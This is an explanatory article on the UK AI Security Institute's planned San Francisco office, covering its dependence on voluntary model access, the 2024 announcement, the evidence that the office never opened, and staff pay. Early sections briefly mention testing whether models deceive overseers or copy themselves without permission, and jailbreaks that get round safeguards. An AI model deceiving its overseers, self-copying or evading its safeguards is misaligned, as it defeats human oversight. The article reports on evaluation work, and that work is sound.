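# The UK AI Security Institute's San Francisco office

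## The institute and its dependence on developers' cooperation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before their public release, and advise ministers on the risks. In May 2024 the government announced that AISI would open its first overseas office, in San Francisco. The case for an office there starts with the fact that AISI has to ask companies for the models it tests, and most of those companies are American.

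### What the institute does

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, in November 2023 while hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its first researchers came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced that April with an initial £100 million in funding. The founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies and academics.

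An evaluation here is a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant features. Researchers might measure how much a model helps an attacker break into a computer network, or attack the model's safeguards to see whether it will give instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. They also look for signs that a model could deceive its overseers or copy itself without their permission.

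AISI does not pass or fail the systems it tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. It can brief ministers, publish findings and urge developers to fix problems, but it cannot fine a company or stop a product's release.

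The AI Security Institute (AISI) website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, put the funding at £80 million in a December 2026 speech, against more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year. The lower figure may be the older one, since the website still names a parent department that no longer runs the institute. On either figure, AISI is small compared with the companies whose products it studies.

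In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its work on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

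### Testing by permission

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its developer releases it. The testers run their evaluations and report the results, and the developer decides what to change and when to launch. The purpose of testing this early is to let the developer repair weaknesses before anyone has had a chance to exploit them. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, finding a weakness after release may be useless because the developer cannot recall the copies.

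The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the founding paper that the institute's research and evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading AI companies had already promised "priority access" to the institute's predecessor, the Taskforce, and the department said it would seek the same for the institute. It was also working on ways for companies to share their expertise, including by seconding staff.

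The companies presumably benefit too. The department argued that tests touching on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon therefore has reason to welcome testers who can draw on the defence and intelligence services. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Developers also have reason to want an outside opinion that customers and politicians will believe. But a company can weigh these incentives against a launch date.

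By the summer of 2026, AISI was receiving early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others "under voluntary agreements", Sandle reported for Reuters. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models each company has shared. In January 2026, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested. This policy may help keep the companies cooperative, but it also makes it hard for Parliament to tell when one has refused access.

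Voluntary access also leaves open what happens when testers find something serious. In a House of Lords debate of June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their public launch. The peer said that some of the weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The peer did not say whether Anthropic had fixed any of the weaknesses first, which greatly affects how alarming the episode is, but the decision to release was Anthropic's either way.

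Months earlier, another parliamentarian had asked more generally what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI judged that a model posed a serious risk of helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 14 January, Narayan (2026) replied that the government believes in regulating AI "at the point of use", and pointed to sector-specific laws. Such laws apply to how a hospital or a bank uses a model, and are poorly suited to stopping a launch in another country.

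### Where the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google and Meta have theirs within about 40 miles to the south, in Mountain View and Menlo Park. Google DeepMind belongs to Google but has its head office in London. San Francisco is eight hours behind London, so the two cities' office hours barely overlap.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that most of the most advanced models are developed by firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The committee attributed AISI's achievements so far to voluntary cooperation from companies and access to talent, and wanted the government to protect both. Both depend on persuading people, many of whom live around San Francisco Bay.

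### The law at the end of 2026

In November 2026 no British law required developers to hand over models for testing before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), published that month, said that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view a day later. It listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model early or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

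On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would explore stronger protections against AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The bill concerned the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A week later ministers tabled an amendment. Its modest stated purpose was to help the government understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

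Critics read the same clause much more broadly. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. On this reading, the law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" merely because an energy company or a data centre used its model.

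The two accounts differ widely, and much of the difference probably depends on regulations that had not yet been made. Even on Smith's reading, the bill would reach developers through the cyber security of essential services, which is much narrower than a general duty to show AISI every new model before launch. The bill was still before Parliament in late November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered amendments from the Lords on the 24th.

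The government has meanwhile argued against the general duty. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law on frontier AI could lose the country its access to the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Reynolds believes that independent testing before release should not become a legal requirement, and that no country could impose such a law alone. The day before, Metreweli had called for such testing to become an established part of AI development. The two positions are compatible, since testing can become a norm without being required by law, but they imply very different levels of trust in the companies.

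The argument over "access" depends on which of two meanings is intended. Reynolds meant access for British users, who could lose it if a developer skipped the British market to avoid its rules. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Who is right depends on how much developers want British customers and how burdensome the tests would be.

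Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI statute, so its 7% must come from something other than such a law, perhaps other laws or commercial choice. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many more releases a testing law would delay or prevent.

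The other meaning concerns AISI itself. Officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, Constantin wrote, citing the Guardian. If they are right, AISI depends on the companies' goodwill because it has no powers, and ministers hesitate to grant it any for fear of losing that goodwill. Fears that officials voiced to a newspaper are thin evidence of what the companies would do, but they help explain why a government in this position would put money and effort into relationships, including by moving some of its staff closer to the firms.

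### The American counterpart

The United States and Britain both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The US institute is part of the Department of Commerce and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. On 1 April 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on how the two governments intended to cooperate. Such memorandums are not normally legally binding. This one took effect immediately, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024).

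The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the partners "intend" to do. The two institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and computing infrastructure, and collaborate on technical research. They would carry out at least one joint test, "explore" staff exchanges, and share information across all their work. Two weeks after the signing, Donelan told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

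The agreement helped only indirectly with AISI's main difficulty. The institutes were to run their joint test on a "publicly accessible model", and nothing in the summary promised either of them access to an unreleased one. They could share information only as each country's laws and their contracts allowed, so a developer's agreement with one institute could apparently keep results from the other. The memorandum did give AISI a working partner in the country where most of the developers were, and British staff a reason to spend time there. It was not in itself a reason to choose California, since the American institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has its main campus in Maryland, near Washington. The government announced the San Francisco office seven weeks after the signing.

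## What the government announced in May 2024

On 20 May 2024, Michelle Donelan announced that AISI would open an office in San Francisco that summer. SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024) carries the full press release, in which the department promised a first team of technical staff under a research director. The new office would be a "complementary branch" of the London headquarters, which had just over 30 technical staff. The London office would keep growing and acquiring the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so the department evidently meant to add a second team rather than move the existing one.

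AISI had only thirty researchers in May 2024, but it had recruited them quickly. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired the institute, published UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) on the same day as the announcement. When he arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. Hiring ten people in California would have enlarged the technical staff by about a third.

### The stated purposes and what they assume

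The department gave three reasons for the office: AISI would be able to recruit from the Bay Area's technology workforce, engage with the largest AI developers and strengthen relations with the United States. UK AISI's two-sentence post, *Announcing our San Francisco office*, mentioned hiring, the US institute and "the wider AI research community", but not the developers. The post is so short that the omission may not be significant. Together, the two lists contain four purposes, each of which could succeed or fail independently.

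Recruitment is the most concrete of the stated aims. The assumption is that a useful number of capable people would work for the British government in San Francisco but would not move to London. San Francisco had plenty of AI talent. According to research by the property firm JLL, cited in CoStar News' *British Government's AI Safety Branch Plans First US Hub in San Francisco* (2024), the city had nearly half of all American AI companies. It also had six major AI research institutions, and no other city had more than three.

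But the same figures show how many employers AISI would be competing with. In the year before the announcement, OpenAI had sublet more than 400,000 square feet of Uber's former headquarters, and Anthropic had taken over 247,000 square feet that once belonged to Snap. Companies that rent that much space usually intend to fill it. So the recruitment case also depends on whether AISI could offer enough pay or sense of purpose to draw people away from these companies.

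AISI's success in hiring in London can support either side of this argument. Its website mentions senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the first 30 or so technical staff, and 23 researchers started between October 2023 and February 2024. This suggests that people with good alternatives wanted to do the work, but also that AISI could hire them without an American office. The most useful figure would be the number of good candidates who turned AISI down because of its location, but the department did not publish it.

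The case for engaging with developers rests on the assumption that distance was one of the things limiting their cooperation. Landi (2024) wrote in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* that the office was meant to get AISI "closer to the tech giants". Being nearby could help with small things, such as fixing a tester's faulty login or hearing that a launch date has moved. People who meet often may also trust each other more, and a company might show a sensitive model to testers it trusts. Proximity would help much less if a company understood what AISI wanted and preferred not to provide it.

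Google DeepMind's head office was already in London, so if being close mattered a great deal, AISI should have received its models earlier, or on better terms, than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only a rough test, because Google DeepMind's Californian parent may have the final word. More recently, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos, Anthropic's April 2026 model, for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By then a San Francisco company was cooperating closely with AISI, though this does not show why.

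Although the US institute's parent agency is in Maryland, the American partnership gave AISI some reason to choose California. The US institute had just established a presence in the Bay Area, so British staff in San Francisco would have had American colleagues to work with. The US Department of Commerce announced that presence on 21 May, a day after the British announcement, in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The US institute also planned to bring the world's AI safety institutes together near San Francisco later that year.

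The Commerce Department did not say how many American colleagues AISI's staff would have in the Bay Area. The British plan assumed that the American base would be large enough to matter and that it would last. It also assumed that the two institutes could recruit in the same place without hindering each other. The Commerce Department intended to use its Bay Area location "to recruit additional talent", which was almost exactly AISI's aim.

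It is also unclear how much of the partnership needed an office. In the press release, the department spoke of sharing research and conducting joint evaluations. In an interview in Seoul on 21 May, Donelan said that AI "doesn't respect geographical boundaries" and that shared knowledge would let governments manage its risks more strategically (LBC, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*, 2024). This is a good argument for sharing results, which governments can do by email. Joint work on an unreleased model, or regular exchanges of staff, would make a stronger case for a permanent base. The April memorandum had only promised to explore staff exchanges, although the AI Security Institute website described it as an agreement that would "enable expert talent transfers".

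The fourth purpose, reaching other researchers, depends on AISI finding ideas and collaborators in the Bay Area that it could not get from London. This is plausible, because much of the discussion in a young field happens in person and goes unpublished. But AISI could already reach researchers through Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which it had released that spring for anyone to use for free. This purpose is the hardest of the four to test because neither the department nor AISI said what success would look like.

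Donelan's own statement was largely about Britain's standing. She said the office represented "British leadership in AI in action" and that opening it was central to her plan to set international standards on AI safety. CNBC's report, which NBC10 Boston carried as *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco*, treated the office partly as an attempt to improve Britain's image as a leading country on AI risk. That aim assumes other governments would take an institute more seriously if it had an office near the industry. Improving Britain's standing was also the only aim the announcement could advance by itself, before AISI had hired anyone or signed a lease for the office.

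### The missing details

The department did not say how many people would work in San Francisco, what the office would cost or who would run it. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that there was no information on which roles AISI would be hiring for, or how many. CoStar News asked AISI for comment and got no reply. It noted that AISI had not disclosed the office's size or location, but reported that officials planned a facility similar to the one in London. Nothing in the press release supports that, and the term "complementary branch" does not indicate the office's size.

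In his report, Hogarth advertised research posts in London and promised that San Francisco roles would open "soon". AISI already had three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, but Hogarth did not say whether one of them would move to the new office or whether it would get a fourth.

The office's legal status would have affected almost everything else about it. The government could have posted British civil servants abroad, but the office would then have done little for local recruitment. It could also have hired people in California under American employment law, as embassies and consulates often do for their local staff. That would have suited the recruitment aim much better, but it would have raised awkward questions about pay and about whether American employees could see everything their London colleagues could. Access mattered because Hogarth wanted AISI's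 evaluations to emphasise risks to national security. The department may have had answers in May 2024, but it did not publish them.

### The week of the Seoul summit

The announcement came on the eve of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May as the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government's official page for the event, features the San Francisco office alongside a set of safety commitments by AI companies and a new international network of safety institutes. Donelan also announced a partnership with Canada's institute on 20 May. Ministers may have announced the office before they could say much about it because they wanted something to show at the summit.

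AISI published its first test results on the same day. In April its researchers had tested five publicly available models, which they did not name. Several had PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and several could complete simpler cyber security challenges but struggled with advanced ones. None could finish longer and more complex tasks without human oversight. All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Because the models were already public, the results could not show whether developers were letting AISI see new models before release, as they had agreed to do at Bletchley Park.

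Three days before the announcement, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued that the voluntary agreements were "fraying". Its *Safety first?* (2024) cited recent reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. Computer Weekly identified Politico as the source and described the access as "agreed". If AISI had only requested the access, the companies had not necessarily broken a promise by failing to provide it.

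AISI's own account was more positive. Hogarth wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies in the field", with more details to follow. Both accounts could be true, since a company can hold friendly discussions about testing for months without handing over a model. But one confirmed test in about six months was modest progress on the promises made at Bletchley Park.

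On 23 May, Chris Bryant, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked in the House of Commons whether the companies had shared their models with AISI before deployment, as the prime minister had pledged they would. Saqib Bhatti, the junior technology minister, agreed that the arrangements were voluntary but did not say whether companies had kept to them (House of Commons, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

Five days later, the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the committee wrote that the lack of access would, "if true", undermine AISI's mission. That caution seems right, as much of the public discussion may have rested on a single news report.

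Companies could decline the tests, and ministers were in no hurry to make access compulsory. In the week before the announcement, Bhatti had said that legislation would come "eventually" and that testing would inform it, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted legislation sooner. It proposed giving AISI and other regulators the power to compel access to models and their training data, and to block releases that looked too dangerous. It pointed out that even cooperative developers usually let testers prompt a model but not examine its training data. Moving the testers to San Francisco would not have given them a right to that data. Bryant told the Commons that a Labour government would bring in binding rules, including compulsory safety testing. More than two years after taking office, Labour had not done so.

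### How much an announcement can prove

The press release is good evidence of the government's public commitment to a San Francisco office and its stated reasons, but weaker evidence of what ministers privately wanted. A government worried that developers were ignoring its testers would be very unlikely to say so in a press release on the eve of a summit with those developers.

The government's release doesn't establish that AISI rented a building or hired anyone. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco* and most of the other news reports drew on that release, so they confirm only that the government issued it. Some accounts also made the plan sound more advanced than it was. Electronic Specifier's article was headlined *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco*, but it described an office due to open that summer. Bhatti told MPs on 23 May that Donelan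 had announced "the launch of an office", which a quick reader could take to mean that the office already existed.

Proof that the office opened would have to come from elsewhere, such as job advertisements for San Francisco, a named director, a lease or a line in the department's accounts. AISI's online list of posts about the organisation, which runs to December 2025, includes the original announcement but no later title reporting that the office had opened. This is only weak evidence that it didn't open, because an institute might open a small office without posting about it.

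On 22 May, two days after the announcement, Rishi Sunak called a general election for 4 July. The office was due to open that summer, most of which would fall after the election, and the press release did not oblige a new government to go ahead. By August, Reuters was reporting that ministers might scrap the plan.

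## What administrative records show happened next

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer's government inherited the plan for a San Francisco office, which the previous government had announced but not carried out. Peter Kyle replaced Donelan as technology secretary, and the new government began reviewing its predecessor's AI spending commitments.

A job advert that AISI published on 24 June 2024, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, gave London as the location and 23 August as the deadline. Five weeks before it appeared, Hogarth had said that San Francisco roles would open soon. The delay means little by itself, because during an election campaign British officials normally put off decisions that a new government might want to make differently, such as renting an office abroad.

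In its first cuts to AI spending, the new government dropped £1.3 billion of planned investment, far more than the office could have cost. This included £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for computing resources for AI research. Labour said that the Conservatives had never funded these promises. According to Verdict's *Labour shelving £1.3bn UK AI funding is ‘setback’ for country’s tech ambitions*, a DSIT spokesperson called the cuts "difficult and necessary spending decisions". They did not directly affect AISI, but that summer was a bad time to ask the Treasury for money to hire people in California.

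### The Reuters report of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, Coulter reported for Reuters that the government was considering scrapping the planned office. Coulter's article is the only known news report with its own source on what happened to the plan after the election.

Coulter attributed the claim to one unnamed person close to DSIT. In the same article, three sources told Reuters that Kyle had sacked Nitarshan Rajkumar, a senior policy adviser and co-founder of AISI, in July. Rajkumar was the only AI researcher Hogarth had found in the department a year earlier. His dismissal shows that the new ministers wanted different advice on AI, though nobody has said he was involved in the San Francisco plan.

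The article strongly implies that the office had not opened. Coulter wrote that it was "originally due to open over the summer" and "would have seen staff hired" at market rates, which Reuters put at upwards of $100,000 each. A few weeks of summer remained, so the office could still have opened only slightly late if ministers had decided to keep it.

Closing the plan down would have saved little compared with the £1.3 billion that ministers had already cut. Ten people on $100,000 each would have cost $1 million a year, or about £760,000 at the exchange rate Reuters used. Rent, pensions and higher salaries could have made the total several times higher, but even £5 million a year would have been less than 0.4% of the earlier cuts. The saving alone is therefore a weak explanation, although small programmes do get cancelled in a spending squeeze, often because few people will defend them.

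Coulter's source said that Labour needed to look different from the Conservatives, and that "reining in the AI safety stuff" was an easy way to do it. This political explanation may be right about the mood in the department, but it is one person's opinion of other people's motives. It also fits poorly with the government's plan to make AISI permanent by having Parliament establish it in law. Ministers could have valued AISI and still thought that an American branch was a poor use of its money.

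Another claim in the article offers a rough check on the source. Apparently the same person told Reuters that Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur writing the government's new AI strategy, would deliver it in September. The government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The source was probably right about the timetable at the time, since someone who attended a Downing Street meeting with Clifford also mentioned a one-month deadline, but plans changed afterwards. Similarly, a minister who was thinking of cancelling the office in August might have chosen in October to keep it.

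A government spokesperson told Reuters that the government recognised the power of AI and remained committed to using it for growth. Coulter's account of that response includes no denial that the office was at risk. A denial would have been easy and helpful if the department had been about to open the office, so its absence is modest evidence that the plan did not survive the summer.

### What AISI and the department published afterwards

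In September 2024, AISI announced an invitation-only conference in San Francisco for 21 and 22 November, aimed mainly at companies that had signed the safety commitments made in Seoul. A member of the public asked DSIT how it had chosen the guests and what the event would cost. DSIT's reply, *Response* (2024), is dated 27 September and is the nearest thing to a freedom of information release about the office. Officials wrote that they intended to keep the number of AISI attendees low and had not yet set the budget for attendance.

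That sounds like a department planning to send a small delegation from London. If AISI had already had a team in San Francisco, or expected one by November, it would have been natural for officials to mention it when answering the question about cost. However, the requester had not asked about an office, and officials answering such requests rarely volunteer extra information.

AISI's first anniversary fell in the same month as the conference. *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reviewed its work. It described several joint testing exercises with the American government and the upcoming first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. It did not mention a San Francisco office, either existing or planned.

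This omission is more significant than most because Hogarth had mentioned the office twice in UK AISI's progress report in May, in the opening summary and in a list of what the team had spent the year building. Six months later, the institute's two most senior managers left it out when they wrote about the partnership it was meant to strengthen. If the office existed, the timing makes the omission even stranger, because the international network was about to hold its first meeting in San Francisco and officials from several governments would have been there to see a new British branch.

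In early 2025 a Treasury minister wrote to Lord St John of Bletso, who had asked about AI governance in a House of Lords debate. In the letter, HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, the minister praised AISI's "strong bilateral links" with foreign institutes and gave as an example its agreement with the US institute, made nine months earlier in April 2024. If a British team was working beside American colleagues by then, it would have been a better example.

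DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2025 covers the period in which the office should have opened. In the *Performance report* (2025), neither Kyle's introduction nor the one by the department's most senior civil servant mentions San Francisco. Kyle wrote mostly about growth and digital government. The civil servant noted AISI's change of name and reported that the department was two years early in meeting its target of basing a quarter of its roles outside London. The department described itself as having "regional offices across the UK" and focused on places like Manchester, where it was to lead a new digital campus.

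A year later, AISI's new director published another review, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It lists ten achievements, including international collaboration, closer work with leading developers, and the strengthening of AISI itself. A San Francisco office would have fitted under any of these three headings, but Beaumont did not mention one. The section on developers covers a research partnership with Google DeepMind and agreements between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

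All the evidence from 2026 places AISI in London. A New York Times reporter visited AISI that May in a government building on Parliament Square, and the resulting article, which The Star carried, mentions no other site. The reporter met Xander Davies, an American who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards. Davies joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for its model transparency team, with a deadline of 7 June 2026, again gave the location as London.

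By 23 November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page offered new staff a choice of a central London office or "similar government offices" in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol. These six seem to be shared buildings where AISI's employees can take a desk, rather than branches of the institute. Since the page lists even these, it would surely mention a desk in San Francisco if there were one. Its only reference to working overseas is an offer of flexibility for "occasional remote work abroad".

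The page still describes AISI as part of DSIT, which had lost responsibility for it four months earlier, but someone had updated the job titles of Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal to show that they had left their posts. A page updated this unevenly might omit an office that opened in the autumn of 2026, but it would almost certainly list one that had been running since 2024.

AISI also tells applicants that the two lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually at least ten. Not every role needs vetting, but most Americans hired in California would have failed the residence test and so could not have done the most sensitive work. If similar rules applied in 2024, officials may have found that the San Francisco team would be less useful than the announcement suggested, though nobody has confirmed that this affected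 the decision.

### How other accounts went wrong

Some writers mistakenly reported that the office had opened. On 21 May, one day after the government promised to open it that summer, techUK (2024), the trade association for Britain's technology industry, wrote that AISI had "opened a new office in San Francisco". techUK was summarising Hogarth's progress report, in which AISI wrote that it was "opening a new office" and, further down, that it had announced its "plans" for one. The mistake is understandable because Hogarth had listed the plan beside things AISI had finished, such as hiring more than 30 researchers.

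Headlines caused similar confusion. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government Opens AI Safety Institute Office in San Francisco* used the present tense, but the article's first sentence used the future tense. Electronic Specifier did the same. People who saw only the headlines would have thought the office already existed.

The error lasted well beyond that week. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, published after the American election of November 2024, listed among AISI's main initiatives that it had "expanded globally with a San Francisco office". The site gave no opening date, address or staff names. Reuters had already reported that the office was in doubt, so the claim probably came from the May announcement or a summary of it.

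The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, made the opposite mistake and treated the matter as decided. Its *The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, published on 6 September 2024, said that the Labour leadership would "no longer contribute significantly" to the San Francisco office. Reuters had reported the story eight days earlier, and PYMNTS's *UK’s Government’s AI Strategy Faces ‘Serious Scaling Back’* repeated it accurately, saying that the government was "weighing" whether to scrap the office.

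AEI did not give a separate source for this. Its account mentions the same £1.3 billion cut, Edinburgh supercomputer, sacked adviser and new strategist as Coulter's, and makes the same comparison with France. It almost certainly came from the Reuters article, without the word "considering". The phrase "contribute significantly" also wrongly suggests a shared project that would continue with less British money. The government had announced a branch of its own institute, and the office would not have existed without British funding.

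AEI may well have been right about the outcome, but in September 2024 it had no better evidence than the Reuters report. Later writers who cite AEI for the cancellation are indirectly citing Reuters's anonymous source. The evidence that the office opened is even weaker, since all the accounts seem to be based on a promise to open it.

### What the missing evidence is worth

A working office usually leaves incidental traces, but there appears to be no job advert, report of a lease, named research director or written answer in Parliament for the San Francisco office. Finding a building should not have been difficult, as CoStar News reported in May 2024 that about 30% of office space in central San Francisco was vacant, compared with 13% nationally.

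Each of these gaps has an innocent explanation. If the government had hired Americans through its consulate, the adverts might have appeared among the consulate's vacancies rather than on AISI's website. A team of four could have borrowed desks at the consulate and needed no lease. The consulate already handled technology policy, according to the government's profile of its *British Consul General in San Francisco*, so AISI's staff would not have seemed unusual there. And Parliament asks about only a small fraction of what departments do.

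The department's accounts are of limited use. DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024), published in September 2024, covers a financial year that ended seven weeks before the announcement. The next volume covers the right months, but departments normally report leases and staff costs as totals, so a small office might not be identifiable. An office costing £5 million would have been about 0.03% of DSIT's £15.1 billion funding for 2025–26. The accounts for 2025–26, which DSIT (2026) published in July, have the same problem.

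The more likely a document would be to mention the office if it existed, the more strongly a missing mention suggests that it didn't. The opening pages of a department's annual report would be unlikely to mention the office, so its absence there is very weak evidence. An annual review by AISI's own managers would be much more likely to mention it, and a page telling job applicants where they can work would almost certainly do so.

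Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that a running office would have had a 90% chance of appearing on the careers page and a 70% chance of appearing in each of the two annual reviews. If the omissions were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 1%. The real chance would be higher, because AISI would have left the office out of all three if it had decided to keep a small American team secret, perhaps for security reasons or to avoid a row about spending. But the office was supposed to recruit people and attract attention to British leadership, and secrecy would have made both harder.

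The careers page mainly rules out an office that was still operating in November 2026. It is weaker evidence against one that opened late in 2024 and closed a year later. The two annual reviews and the lack of any report of a closure are further evidence against that possibility. Journalists were already interested, and closing the government's first overseas AI safety office would have been more newsworthy than quietly failing to open it.

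The planned office very probably (about 90%) never opened as the staffed branch that Donelan announced. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether there was a smaller presence, such as one or two AISI employees working from the consulate or spending long periods with the American institute. The available evidence can't rule that out, but there is no sign of it.

How the plan ended is much less clear. Coulter's source said only that ministers were considering scrapping it. They may have done so, or they may never have approved the money, in which case there might be no decision to find. The office probably did not open, but the evidence does not establish that ministers cancelled it.

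A freedom of information request could probably settle most of this. The Cabinet Office, which now oversees AISI, could say how many of the institute's staff have been based in California since May 2024, what it spent on premises there and when anyone decided to stop. DSIT withheld the guests' names from its 2024 reply about the conference because they were personal data, but staff numbers, spending and dates should not raise that problem.

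## Pay and recruitment data

In May 2024, UK AISI justified the planned office partly as a way to "tap global talent" on both sides of the Atlantic. The office apparently never opened, so AISI has had to hire in Britain, and its staff numbers show how successful that has been.

### Growth without a Californian office

AISI had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024). By 20 May it had just over 30. It was adding about two researchers a month but needed three or four a month to meet the target. AISI therefore had good reason to look for people somewhere new when Donelan announced the office.

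By July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had "over 100 technical staff". It had grown from about 30 to 100 in 26 months, a net gain of nearly three people a month, so it more than tripled in size and sped up its hiring without a Californian branch. At a steady pace, it would only just have reached 50 by the end of 2024. These figures are rough because AISI publishes round numbers and updates them irregularly. One page of its website still gave the total as "over 30" in February 2026. The Star put the whole workforce, technical or not, at roughly 100 in May.

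AISI also recruited some very senior people. When Hogarth was hiring for the Taskforce in July 2023, a potential recruit doubted that he would get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who then led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined about seven months later. But Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and AISI's other two research directors came from Oxford. These hires are better evidence that Britain has a strong supply of AI researchers than that people in California will move.

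If AISI is short of good candidates, the shortage is probably worst for the most senior roles, which very few people can do. By October 2026, Irving and Gal had left their posts, and AISI was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. That vacancy and the other seven on its job board were all in London.

### Base salary and allowance

AISI splits the pay of its technical staff into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The base is presumably close to what other civil servants of similar rank earn, and the allowance raises the total to a level a machine learning researcher might accept. AISI tells applicants that the allowance is an ordinary part of their pay and that they can spend it however they like.

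The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, from September 2026, lists five pay levels. The lowest pays £65,000 to £75,000, including a base salary of £39,850. The highest pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. The second-highest level has the same base salary and a smaller allowance.

AISI contributes 28.97% to employees' pensions, a rate few private employers would match, but only on the base salary. For someone whose full salary is £145,000, that comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if the rate applied to the full salary.

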